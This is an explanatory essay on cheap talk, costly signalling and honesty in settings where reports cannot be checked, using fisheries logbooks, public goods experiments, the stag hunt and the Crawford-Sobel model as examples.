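# Cooperation when reports cannot be checked: cheap talk, signalling and honesty preferences

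## The problem of reports that nobody can check

People who work together often know things that their partners do not. A team member knows how hard he worked and how much of a burden the work was, but his colleagues have only his word for it. An unverifiable report is a statement about the speaker's information, past acts or intentions that others cannot check before they act on it. Game theorists, who study mathematically decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, study when people should believe such reports.

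Commercial fishing relies largely on reports of this sort. Skippers record their own catch in a paper or electronic logbook, and authorities combine the logbooks with scientific measurements of the stock to make forecasts and set quotas. The method is quick and cheap (Ter Meer, 2015, *Understanding and Increasing Ethical Behaviour Through Mechanism Design*), but a skipper can write down less than he caught. Scientists, regulators and other crews fishing the same stock don't see what he caught or threw back, because few outsiders are on board. In Belgium, which has around 60 fishing vessels, scientific sampling covers 1.5 per cent of trips (Allen, 2026, *Casting a wider net*). Where data are scarce, regulators may cut quotas as a precaution, and fishers often experience the cut as arbitrary. An honest skipper can thus have his quota cut because nobody can tell his log from a false one.

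All of New Zealand's commercial fishing vessels had electronic logbooks by the end of 2019. From August 2023 the government added cameras to some of them, and reviewers compared a sample of the footage with the logs. *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024), a briefing to the fisheries minister, compares what vessels reported with cameras on board with what the same vessels had reported from 2018 until the cameras were installed. Reported discards rose 30 per cent by volume, reported encounters with albatrosses rose 3.7-fold, and trawlers' reports of discarded undersized snapper rose 12.8-fold.

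It is hard to say how much of that is lying. In RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024), the head of the industry body Seafood New Zealand allowed for seasonal swings but attributed most of the rise to crews taking more care, while Greenpeace called it mass under-reporting. Some of the multiples probably rest on small counts, since Bolger gave a 2.5-fold increase in dolphin captures in February 2024 and RNZ gave a sevenfold one two months later. Fisheries New Zealand, the regulator, produced a more modest statistical estimate for seabirds caught on bottom longlines, with fishers' reporting rate 1.6 to 2.2 times as high with cameras as without. Still, all of these figures show an increase, and it looks as if skippers had been leaving things out, whether deliberately or through carelessness.

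In Australia, Emery, Noriega and colleagues, in *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*, found that logbooks and cameras gave similar figures for the fish that boats kept and less similar ones for the fish they threw back, with large differences between boats. The figures for kept fish probably match better partly because those fish come ashore, where somebody else can weigh them. Cameras reduce the problem but don't remove it. In New Zealand, 218 of 856 registered vessels had cameras in July 2025, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Regulatory Impact Statement Amendments to the Fisheries Act 1996*, and officials had reviewed around 27 per cent of the footage from the year to June 2025, according to Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras*.

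### Three kinds of report

"Cod have grown scarce on this ground" is a report about what the speaker knows. Economists call the private fact behind it a hidden type, a term that covers anything an agent privately is or knows, such as its costs, how much it values something, or the state of the world. "I threw back two tonnes last week" is a report about what the speaker has done, which economists call a hidden action. "I will stay out of the nursery grounds next month" is a promise.

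A statement about what the speaker knows or has done is already true or false when she makes it, but a promise is not, and she can still make it true. For this reason Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the theory of costless messages, say that a listener judging a stated plan, unlike one judging a stated fact, should also ask whether the speaker would want to carry it out once believed.

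People seem to treat reports about what they know differently from reports about what they do, even when theory predicts no difference. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2013), in *Lying about what you know or about what you do?*, had two players each decide whether to contribute to a common project. Only one of them knew what the project would return, and her partner could not see whether she contributed. She could send a message either about the return or about her own contribution. In theory, the subject of the message should have made no difference. But informed players withheld their money less often, and so lied less often, when the message was about their own contribution. A finding about one kind of report may therefore not apply to another.

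### A game with hidden contributions

Much of the experimental evidence on contributing comes from the linear public goods game. In the version that Ter Meer uses, with parameters that are standard in the field, four players receive 20 points each. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whoever contributed. Since 1.6 divided by 4 is 0.4, a player who gives *c* points, in a group that gives *C* points altogether, ends up with

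20 − *c* + 0.4 × *C*.

If all four give everything, the pot holds 80 points, grows to 128 and pays each player 32. If all four keep everything, each ends with 20. The group is plainly better off giving. For the single player the sums look different:

| | The other three give everything | The other three keep everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player gives 20 | 32 | 8 |
| Player keeps 20 | 44 | 20 |

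Keeping earns a player 12 points more than giving in both columns. The gap is the same for any contributions by the others in between, because a player who gives a point loses 1 and gets back 0.4, whatever the others do. The other three players also gain 0.4 each from that point, so the group as a whole gains. A choice is dominant when it is best whatever the others do, and keeping everything is dominant for a selfish player, one who cares only about his own points.

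If the players are selfish, the game's only Nash equilibrium is therefore for all of them to keep their shares. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only his own. It is not an equilibrium for all four to give, because any one of them could raise his payoff from 32 points to 44 by keeping his share.

Promises do not help selfish players cooperate in this game. Farrell and Rabin analyse its two-player relative, the prisoner's dilemma, in which partners choose between high and low effort. A partner who promises high effort would like the other to work hard whatever she plans to do herself, and she has no reason to keep her promise even if the other believes it. The other partner does better by slacking even if he is convinced.

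### What reciprocity, punishment and reputation need

Real groups do better than this, partly because many people are not selfish in the sense above. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they believe others contribute more. Others will give up some of their own points to punish those who hold back. In Ter Meer's version of the game, a player can spend one point to take three from somebody else. Both behaviours can keep contributions up over several rounds, but they depend on players having some indication of what others contribute.

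A conditional cooperator bases his giving on what he believes the others gave. If he can see their contributions, a generous round gives him reason to be generous in the next, but if they are hidden he has to guess or rely on what the others tell him. But hiding contributions does not always harm cooperation. Ter Meer cites two experiments without feedback on contributions in which giving stayed stable over time, compared with groups that received feedback. A plausible explanation is that people who never see others hold back are not prompted to do so themselves. Such groups have no way, however, to reward members who give.

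Unreliable reports weaken punishment more directly. Ter Meer describes an experiment by Grechenig and colleagues in which the computer sometimes replaced a player's true contribution with a random number before showing it to the group. Punishment kept contributions high when the displayed figures were accurate 100 or 90 per cent of the time, but cooperation broke down at 50 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, players earned no more on average than groups that could not punish. In another experiment that Ter Meer summarises, Ambrus and Greiner introduced a small chance that a real contribution would show up as zero. Harsher punishment, which took six points for each one spent, kept contributions high, but players still earned no more than groups without punishment because they kept punishing instead of relying on the threat.

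In these experiments, the experimenters supplied the false figures. When players report their own contributions, the errors are skewed upwards, because a player who gave little can avoid a fine by claiming to have given a lot. A player who did give a lot may still be fined because the others do not believe him.

Reputation has the same weakness. People use a record of someone's past conduct to decide how to treat him. If that record consists of his own announcements, a player who kept everything and announced 20 has the same record as a player who gave 20 and announced it. A reputation for honesty is no easier to build if nobody ever learns which announcements were false.

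Players have a reason to overstate their past contributions when some of the others are conditional cooperators, who give more if they believe others do. Each extra point that a false announcement leads another player to contribute earns the liar 0.4 points. Among purely selfish players, a lie would gain nothing because nobody's giving depends on beliefs about the others. Ter Meer therefore predicts that such players would give nothing and say so, whether or not they mind lying. In the experiment that Ter Meer ran in Cologne with Bernd Irlenbusch, most players overstated their contributions at least once.

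Honest reports can replace monitoring, because they let conditional cooperators know when others are contributing and let punishers know whom to punish. But honesty does not by itself give anyone a reason to contribute. A selfish player who could not bring himself to lie would keep his 20 points and truthfully report a contribution of zero.

### When a message tells the listener nothing

Announcements in the public goods game are cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing, bind no one and cannot be checked. Whether they can inform anyone depends on who would send them. Farrell and Rabin show this with a firm, Rayco, that is about to hire a worker, Sally. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco thinks the two equally likely. Rayco gets 1 from putting a high-ability Sally in a demanding job, 3 from putting a low-ability Sally in an undemanding job, and 0 from either mismatch.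 Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. That job is worth 2 to her in either case, while the undemanding job is worth 0 to her if her ability is high and 1 if it is low.

Suppose Sally says that her ability is high. A rational listener revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, which compares how likely each type was to send the message:

P(high | message) = P(message | high) × P(high) / [P(message | high) × P(high) + P(message | low) × P(low)].

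If an able Sally always made the claim and a less able one made it only half the time, the probability of high ability would rise from 1/2 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The claim would carry some information because an able Sally would be more likely to make it. If both types always make it, the probability stays at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 1/2, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

If Rayco took Sally at her word anyway, a less able Sally would gain by claiming high ability, getting 2 instead of 1, and Rayco would be wrong to believe her. Different wording does not help. If two messages gave Sally different chances of the demanding job, both types would send the one with the better chance, and the other would go unused. Every message that Sally actually sends must therefore lead to the same decision. This result is general, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture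 slides, lists games in which the sender always wants the same action from the receiver among those with no informative equilibrium.

Rayco still thinks Sally is as likely to be able as not, so it expects 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one. It therefore offers everybody the undemanding job. An able Sally and Rayco each get 0, even if she truthfully says she is able, because Rayco can't rule out a lie. If Rayco could believe her, she would get 2 and Rayco would get 1.

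Economists call this kind of outcome a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines it as one in which the sender's strategy does not depend on her type and the receiver's strategy does not depend on the message. The sender has no reason to send informative messages if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver has no reason to listen if the messages are uninformative. Such an equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game, including games where the sender has no motive to lie. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd in those cases, because people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the sender would want them to believe it. Sally, however, has a reason to want to be believed even when her message is false.

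In the public goods game, a player who gave 20 points would like the conditional cooperators to believe that he gave 20, and so would a player who gave nothing. If both announce 20, listeners who believed beforehand that half the group had given should still believe it afterwards.

### Four views of what could make a report credible

Each of the main proposals for solving this problem changes one of the argument's assumptions. The first holds that a report is credible to the extent that speaker and listener want the same decision to follow from the truth. The second holds that people should believe costly signals, which are observable acts whose cost differs between types, such as a course of study that a less able Sally would find too hard to be worth taking. The third changes the
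 setting, either through rules under which no agent gains by misreporting or through repeated dealings in which a lie today harms the liar later. The fourth supposes that some agents dislike lying itself, so their reports carry information even where a selfish speaker's would not. Farrell and Rabin build their own theory on a Sally who tells the truth only when it benefits her, but they concede in a footnote that real people seem to lie less than such a theory predicts.

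## First view: talk informs only as far as interests agree

Rayco learns nothing from Sally's claim to high ability because a less able Sally would make it too. Farrell and Rabin compare this with a version in which only one payoff changes: the demanding job would exhaust a less able Sally, so it is worth 0 to her instead of 2. She now does best to admit to low ability, which gets her the undemanding job and a payoff of 1, and an able Sally does best to claim high ability. Rayco still can't check what Sally says, and talking still has no direct effect on her payoff, but Rayco can believe either statement because a lie would get her the job that is worse for both of them.

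Most cases fall between these two. The speaker wants the listener to know roughly how things stand, but to act a little more generously than the truth warrants. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can convey.

### How precise a biased speaker can be

Suppose a skipper knows how plentiful cod are on a fishing ground, and the regulator who sets the quota has only his report to guide her. The true abundance, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants the quota *q* to match the abundance, and her loss is (*q* − *t*)². The skipper wants a quota of *t* + *b*, and his loss is (*q* − *t* − *b*)². Both know *b*, the skipper's bias.

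The skipper cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator believed exact figures, he would report *t* + *b*. If she subtracted *b* from his report, he would add 2*b*, and so on. But Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise talk. If the regulator distinguishes only between "scarce" and "plentiful", a skipper with a fairly poor ground has to choose between a quota slightly below what he wants and one far above it. He may well prefer the lower quota, in which case he has no reason to lie.

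Crawford and Sobel showed, under fairly general assumptions, that every equilibrium has this form. The speaker divides the range of possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem stands.)

The skipper's incentives determine the lengths of the intervals. Let the boundaries be *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, *t*₂, ..., *t*ₙ = 1. When the regulator hears that the abundance lies between two neighbouring boundaries, every value in between is equally likely, and with squared losses her best quota is the midpoint.

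Now take a skipper whose ground lies exactly on the boundary *t*ᵢ. He must be indifferent between reporting the interval below him and the one above. If he strictly preferred the upper one, so would skippers with slightly poorer grounds, and they would misreport. His loss depends only on how far the quota is from *t*ᵢ + *b*, so he is indifferent when that point lies halfway between the two midpoints:

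*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ × [(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. A skipper who wants a bigger quota is tempted to report high, so high reports have to be vaguer. The quota that follows a high report must be large enough that skippers with only middling grounds would not want it.

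If the lowest interval has length *d*, the *n* intervals have lengths *d*, *d* + 4*b*, *d* + 8*b* and so on, and they must add up to 1:

*n* × *d* + 2*b* × *n* × (*n* − 1) = 1.

Since *d* has to be positive, *n* intervals are possible only if 2*b* × *n* × (*n* − 1) is less than 1. For *b* = 0.04, that expression is 0.96 with four intervals and 1.6 with five, so at most four are possible, and *d* is (1 − 0.96)/4, or 0.01. For *b* = 0.12, it is 0.48 with two intervals and 1.44 with three, so at most two are possible, and *d* is 0.26. Two intervals require 4*b* to be less than 1. When *b* is 1/4 or more, a single interval covers the whole range, so the skipper's report carries no information.

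| Bias *b* | Lengths of the intervals | Quotas that follow | Regulator's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.013 |
| 0.12 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.13, 0.63 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

(An interval of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to the average loss, because the truth falls in it with probability *L* and the mean squared error inside it is *L*²/12.)

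Communication fails here well before interests are opposed. A skipper with a bias of 0.25 agrees with the regulator that richer grounds should have larger quotas, but he wants each quota to be a quarter of the scale higher than she does, and that difference is enough that she can learn nothing from what he says.

The skipper also suffers from not being believed. His average loss is the regulator's plus *b*², or about 0.0148 when *b* is 0.04. If he could not lie, and she knew it, she would always set the quota at *t* and he would lose only *b*², or 0.0016, about a ninth as much.

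The model sets an upper limit on what talk can convey, and people may not reach it. With a bias of 0.04, there are equilibria with one, two or three intervals as well as four. Both sides do better on average with four, but Farrell and Rabin doubt that people always reveal as much as their incentives allow. In one of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it hires her for that task and she gets 2. If she keeps quiet, Rayco does best to make her a well-paid manager who picks the task herself, and she gets 3. There is an equilibrium in which she tells, but it requires Rayco to interpret every possible remark, even "I'd rather not tell you", as naming one of the tasks. If Rayco took that remark at its plain English meaning, Sally would say it.

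### Announcing what one will do

A promise to cooperate raises a further difficulty, because the speaker can still decide whether to make it true. Farrell and Rabin give two tests. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what she announced. When two colleagues want to eat together and one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", her message passes both tests. She gains nothing by sending her colleague to the wrong restaurant, and once she thinks he is on his way, she wants to go there too.

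The two tests give different results in the stag hunt. Artemis and Calliope each decide whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. Each cell lists Artemis's payoff first, then Calliope's.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

There are two equilibria in which neither hunter would switch alone, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt rabbits. The first is better for both but riskier. If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*, she expects a payoff of 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is above 7/8.

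Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. Her message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 from the stag but only 8 from rabbits. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that it is not self-signalling. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7. She would say "stag" whatever she intended, so, he argued, Calliope learns nothing from the message.

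Farrell had replied to this objection in 1988 that it depends on when Artemis makes up her mind. If she has already chosen rabbits, she has every reason to say "stag". If she speaks before choosing and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to keep her word. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, describes the disagreement as being about whether a statement must be self-signalling as well as self-committing to secure coordination. Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would usually lead the two hunters to hunt stag.

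Gary Charness tested both claims with 252 participants in Barcelona (*Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000). One player in each pair marked a slip of paper to say which action she intended to take, and the pairs changed every round. Some groups played a stag hunt without messages. Others played it with messages, which the speaker wrote either before or after choosing her action. Still other groups played a prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish player should defect whatever she has announced.

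| Game | Speakers who announced the cooperative action | Pairs in which both took it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

When the message came first, Aumann's prediction failed badly. How much a player stood to lose by hunting stag alone made little difference, although the confidence she needed in her partner rose from 2/3 to 7/8 across Charness's versions. Reversing the order lowered cooperation sharply, as Farrell had suggested. Results with the reversed order varied a lot. Two of the six groups hunted stag almost throughout, and two settled on rabbits. On the strictest test, Charness could not distinguish these six groups from groups without messages.

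The order of the two steps shouldn't matter to fully rational selfish players, so part of the effect is probably psychological. Charness suggests that choosing first made people notice how self-serving the message could be. Talk may also work less well when both players speak. Charness reports that when Clark and colleagues had both players send messages, players chose the efficient action 42 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent without messages. When Charness reran the game with the same payoffs but only one speaker, 84 per cent of pairs reached the efficient outcome, though the participants also came from a different population.

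The prisoner's dilemma results fit the selfish theory much better. Most speakers promised in writing to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did, and listeners cooperated about as rarely. A speaker who broke a promise to a cooperating partner gained 30 pesetas, about 20 US cents. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment on the games of prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken, similarly found that when the payoffs gave players no reason to believe a message, seeing what their partner did in the previous round helped more than talk.

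### Talk in the linear public goods game

A promise to give all 20 points in the linear public goods game fails both tests. The speaker wants the others to believe her whether or not she means it, and their belief gives her no reason to keep the promise. Selfish listeners wouldn't respond even if they believed her, since keeping their points is the dominant strategy.

Talking nevertheless raises contributions in some experiments. Cox and Stoddard (2018), in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, review several in which people talked face to face or in a free chat. Exchanging only numbers seems to help much less. Costa and Moreira (2012), in *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision*, describe an experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which speech and chat strongly increased cooperation but numerical messages had no effect.

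Farrell and Rabin offer a partial explanation. They read the evidence as showing that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often treat it as a coordination game, since many want to cooperate if the other does. For these conditional cooperators, a promise is self-committing again. It still isn't self-signalling, because a free-rider would also want others to believe it, so the players are roughly in the position of Artemis and Calliope. But the 2 per cent that Charness found suggests that one cannot rely on this, at least when the promise is a tick on a slip of paper.

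### When the group needs only some contributions

Many joint projects need a certain number of contributors and gain nothing from more. Members' interests overlap more in these projects than in the linear game, because a member whose contribution is decisive may want to make it. The others don't know how much she would give up by contributing.

Suppose that a project needs contributions from two of a group's three members and is worth 1 to each member if it succeeds, and that each member's private cost of contributing is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without talk, a member should contribute if her cost is below the chance that exactly one of the other two contributes. If everyone contributes when her cost is below ½, that chance is 2 × ½ × ½, or ½, so this is an equilibrium. The project then succeeds half the time. In 3 cases out of 8, only one member contributes and the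 project fails, and in 1 case out of 8, all three contribute when two would be enough.

Suppose each player first says whether she is willing to contribute, and the group draws lots if all three are. If exactly two volunteer, each knows that the project depends on her and wants to keep her word. A player with a low cost may still be tempted to say no and let the other two contribute, but she then risks losing the project if only one of them is willing. In the symmetric equilibrium, players volunteer when their cost is below about 0.63. The project succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, and nobody contributes to a project that fails. Talk recovers only part of what the group loses to private information, because the project is always worth doing: two contributions cost at most 2 in total, and the three members gain 3 between them.

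Laboratory groups have struggled to achieve even the limited gains from talk that shared interests allow. In *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991) gave three players private endowments and paid a benefit to all three if two of them contributed. Without messages, players behaved much as the equilibrium predicts. When they could first send a yes-or-no message, they relied heavily on the messages they received but were less systematic in what they sent. Costa and Moreira report that talk did not improve efficiency.

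Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2017), in *How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Threshold Public Goods Games*, again used groups of three and a threshold of two, but with private costs. They compared simple yes-or-no messages, numbers from a larger range, and unrestricted text chat. They first calculated the largest gain each kind of message could bring. This is possible because, as Farrell and Rabin note, every cheap-talk equilibrium amounts to a set of rules under which nobody gains by misreporting, so the best such rules set a limit on what talk can achieve. Groups gained significantly only from chat, and their gains reached the theoretical limit.

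Selfishness was therefore probably not the only reason yes-or-no messages and numbers had limited effect, since selfish players could in principle have gained from talk too. Chat lets people agree on who pays and who sits out, and check that they have understood one another. It also lets them make promises in their own words, which may influence players more than a number does. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

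Costa and Moreira show why a larger vocabulary may add little for selfish players. Suppose two partners each value a project at somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the project costs 120. Without talk neither pays anything, because neither would pay for it all and the chance that the other pays her share is too small. With a yes-or-no message, each can say yes if her value is above 60 and pay 60 if both say yes. The project then goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, although it would be worthwhile 32 per cent of the time. If partners instead named their values and the keener one paid more, a partner who values the project at 90 would claim a lower figure. Costa and Moreira prove that, when partners report truthfully, no finite set of messages makes the project more likely to go ahead than yes and no do. In their experiment, people contributed even without talk.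 Talk reduced the number of contributions wasted on failed projects but didn't make projects more likely to succeed.

### When every player would announce a contribution

Chang (2020), in *Should the Talk be Cheap in Contribution Games?*, finds that the announcement game for public goods has no informative equilibrium. The proof covers symmetric equilibria in which players who value the good more are more willing to contribute. The result is more negative than for the threshold game because an additional contributor affects the others' incentives differently in the two games.

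In Chang's game each contribution makes the next one more worthwhile, so players are more willing to contribute when others announce that they will. A player who doesn't intend to contribute would therefore like to announce that she will, so that the others contribute and she benefits. Because announcements are free and not binding, players of every type make them, and they stop being informative. In the threshold game two contributions are enough, and a third adds nothing. A player with a high cost who says yes may make it less clear which two should contribute, so she does better to say no and hope that the other two go ahead.

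Chang gets the opposite result for a club good, which benefits only those who contribute. Restricting the benefit this way achieves what a richer language could not. A player who announces a contribution and then drops out gets nothing from the others' giving, so a false announcement is pointless. With enough rounds of talk, players can begin by announcing a contribution and withdraw step by step if they see too few others planning to contribute, until exactly the right ones remain.

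### Exaggerating what a project will return

In the games above, members know their own costs or values. In other games, each member knows something about how good the project is for everyone. Cox and Stoddard give the example of farmers deciding whether to adopt practices that reduce nutrient runoff. Each farmer has her own estimate of how well the practices work, and the farmers would decide better if they pooled their estimates. But each also benefits when her neighbours clean up the water, so she has a reason to sound more optimistic than she is.

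In their experiment, groups of three stayed together for ten rounds. Each player had one token to keep or contribute. Every contributed token returned either 1.1 or nothing to each member, with equal probability (the standard game described earlier had a fixed return of 0.4). Before deciding, each player privately saw a "High" or "Low" signal about the return that was correct 80 per cent of the time, and then sent the others the message "High" or "Low". Players never learned what signals the others had seen.

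Messages should not help selfish players cooperate, just as Sally's claim about her ability is uninformative when she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. A player with a low signal would also send "High", since that could only encourage the others to contribute and didn't oblige her to do so. A selfish player who ignores the messages and has only her own high signal expects a return of 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 per token contributed, which is less than the 1 she gets by keeping it, so she doesn't contribute.

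The players were far more truthful than that. They reported high signals truthfully 98 per cent of the time and low signals, which they could gain by exaggerating, 89 per cent of the time. Most contributed when at least two of the three pieces of information they had were favourable, even if the unfavourable one was their own signal. This corrected many of the mistakes players made when they had only a misleading signal.

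Cox and Stoddard could therefore calculate what a lie was worth against these trusting partners. Take a player with a low signal whose two partners tell the truth and follow the majority. Her message changes their decisions only if their own signals are split, and she gains only if the return is really high. Her signal is wrong with probability 0.2. If it is, the others' signals are split with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, and winning over both partners brings her 2 × 1.1 tokens:

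0.2 × 0.32 × 2.2 = 0.141,

or 14.1 per cent of her endowment. Cox and Stoddard then raised this gain in two ways. In one version the return was 0.8 or 0.3, so that the others' tokens were always worth having. In the other, signals were correct only 70 per cent of the time, which made it likelier that a low signal was wrong and that the partners' signals were split. Players reported low signals truthfully less often in both.

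Cox, De Geest and colleagues (2026), in *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, varied the gain from lying by varying group size. In a larger group, a successful exaggeration wins over more contributors, but a single message is less likely to change the majority. With returns of 1.2 or 0.04 and signals correct 70 per cent of the time, the gain is larger in groups of seven than in groups of three, and smallest in groups of 21. If people lied in proportion to the gain, groups of 21 should have been the most truthful.

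| Experiment | Group size | Gain from exaggerating a low signal, as a share of the endowment | Low signals reported truthfully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cox and Stoddard, original | 3 | 14.1% | 89% |
| Cox and Stoddard, smaller range of returns | 3 | 25.6% | significantly fewer |
| Cox and Stoddard, weaker signals | 3 | 27.7% | significantly fewer |
| Cox and colleagues | 3 | 32.6% | 79% |
| Cox and colleagues | 7 | 43.1% | 75% |
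| Cox and colleagues | 21 | 23.9% | 75% |

Groups of 21 were no more truthful than groups of seven, and they were significantly less truthful than groups of three even though they had less to gain from lying. Cox and colleagues suggest that players thought more about how many people a lie might sway than about how rarely it would change the outcome. Misreporting seems to depend on the incentive people perceive, which can differ from the one a theorist calculates.

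The extra lying did not cancel out the benefit of having more people to listen to. In groups of three, 18 per cent of players with a wrongly low signal contributed without messages, and 51 per cent contributed with them. In groups of 21, the share rose from 23 to 68 per cent. Messages also reduced contributions to bad projects. In the larger groups, the share of players with a wrongly high signal who contributed fell from 70 per cent without messages to 36 per cent with them.

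The first view correctly predicts the direction of most of these changes. When Cox and Stoddard raised the gain from lying with the group size fixed, players lied more, and in Charness's experiment people mostly kept promises they had little reason to break but mostly broke those they made in the prisoner's dilemma. But the view cannot account for the level of honesty. A selfish player should lie every time, whether lying gains her an average of 14 or 28 per cent of her endowment. More people lie as the gain grows, which suggests that many of them weigh something else against it and differ in how much weight they give it. Of the 96 players in Cox and Stoddard's original version, 75 were truthful in all ten rounds. Their honesty fits a wider pattern of overcommunication, in which senders reveal more than the most informative equilibrium for selfish players allows.

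Fear of being found out explains at most part of this truthfulness. Players watched for signs of lying. For instance, they were less likely to contribute after someone sent "High", was not contradicted by both partners, and then kept her token. But truthfulness persisted in the tenth round, which everyone knew was the last, when a reputation for honesty was no longer useful.

Players were substantially less truthful when Cox and Stoddard asked them to decide in advance what to send after each possible signal. Thinking the game through beforehand may have made the advantage of lying easier to see, much as choosing before speaking seems to have done in the stag hunt. People also looked for ways to avoid an outright lie. In an earlier experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, which Cox and Stoddard describe, informed leaders often called an intermediate return "high". When they could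 also say that the return was "intermediate or high", they often used that kind of wording, which was vague but true.

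## Second view: a report is believed when it would cost a liar more

Sally could not talk Rayco into giving her the demanding job, because she would have claimed high ability whether or not she had it. She might do better by taking a hard course. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that a course can convince an employer even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able workers find it easier than less able workers do.

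The same reasoning applies to someone who wants a partner's trust. Suppose a skipper wants neighbouring crews to share a fishing ground with him, and their trust is worth *G* to him whether or not he is reliable. They can't see what he does at sea, but they can see how many days he spends ashore on a course that teaches him nothing. A reliable skipper loses *s* for each day on the course, while an unreliable one loses a larger amount, *t*, because he would have spent the day overfishing.

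Say the crews trust anyone who attends for at least *e* days. An unreliable skipper stays away if attending would cost him at least as much as the trust is worth, so that *t* × *e* ≥ *G*. A reliable one attends if *s* × *e* ≤ *G*. Both conditions hold when

*G*/*t* ≤ *e* ≤ *G*/*s*.

Economists call the result a separating equilibrium, because the types behave differently and observers can tell them apart. With *G* = 10, *s* = 1 and *t* = 2, any requirement between 5 and 10 days works. At 5 days, an unreliable skipper would give up 10 to get something worth 10, so he gains nothing by enrolling. A reliable skipper gives up 5, half the value of the trust, to prove that he was already reliable, and keeps a gain of 5.

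He may have to spend more than that. If the crews expect 8 days, reliable skippers attend for 8 days and unreliable ones don't attend at all, so the crews never see a reason to change their minds. The reliable skippers then keep only 2, and the crews learn no more than they would have from 5 days.

The gap between *G*/*t* and *G*/*s* exists because an extra day always costs the unreliable skipper more. Any increase in trust that would persuade him to attend for longer would more than persuade a reliable skipper. This property is called single crossing, because a curve showing how much trust one type needs for each number of days crosses the other type's curve only once. If *s* and *t* were equal, the crews could keep unreliable skippers out only by asking for so many days that reliable ones gained nothing either.

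### When everyone behaves alike

There can also be a pooling equilibrium, in which both types do the same thing and observers keep their initial beliefs. Suppose the crews will trust a skipper who is at least 50% likely to be reliable. If nine skippers in ten are reliable and none attends the course, the crews trust them all and every skipper gets 10. Separation would leave the reliable skippers with 5 and the unreliable ones with nothing. The crews would gain from separation because they would no longer share the ground with unreliable skippers, but the reliable skippers would be better off if the course did not exist.

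If only three in ten skippers are reliable, the crews trust nobody without a signal. A signal that only reliable skippers send then raises their payoff from 0 to 5. Costly signals therefore help reliable people most where people trust each other least.

Pooling can be wasteful too. When most skippers are reliable, the crews might still distrust anyone who attends the course for fewer than 3 days. Attending for 3 days would cost reliable skippers 3 and unreliable ones 6. Both kinds would find it worthwhile, so the crews would learn nothing from who attended.

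The cost of separation doesn't fall as unreliable types become rarer. *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms* (2021), which applies Spence's conditions to an evolving population, points out that high types keep paying even when low types have almost vanished. With one unreliable skipper in a thousand, the other 999 would together spend at least 4,995 to set themselves apart from him.

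### Honest signals can be cheap

Biologists have a version of the same idea called the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s. It holds that animals' ornaments show their quality, and must handicap the animal to keep the display honest (Clifton, Braun and Abrams, 2015, *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments*). The usual example is the peacock's huge tail, which only a fit bird can sustain. Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of the principle in 1990, in which signals are honest and burden all signallers, but burden worse signallers more.

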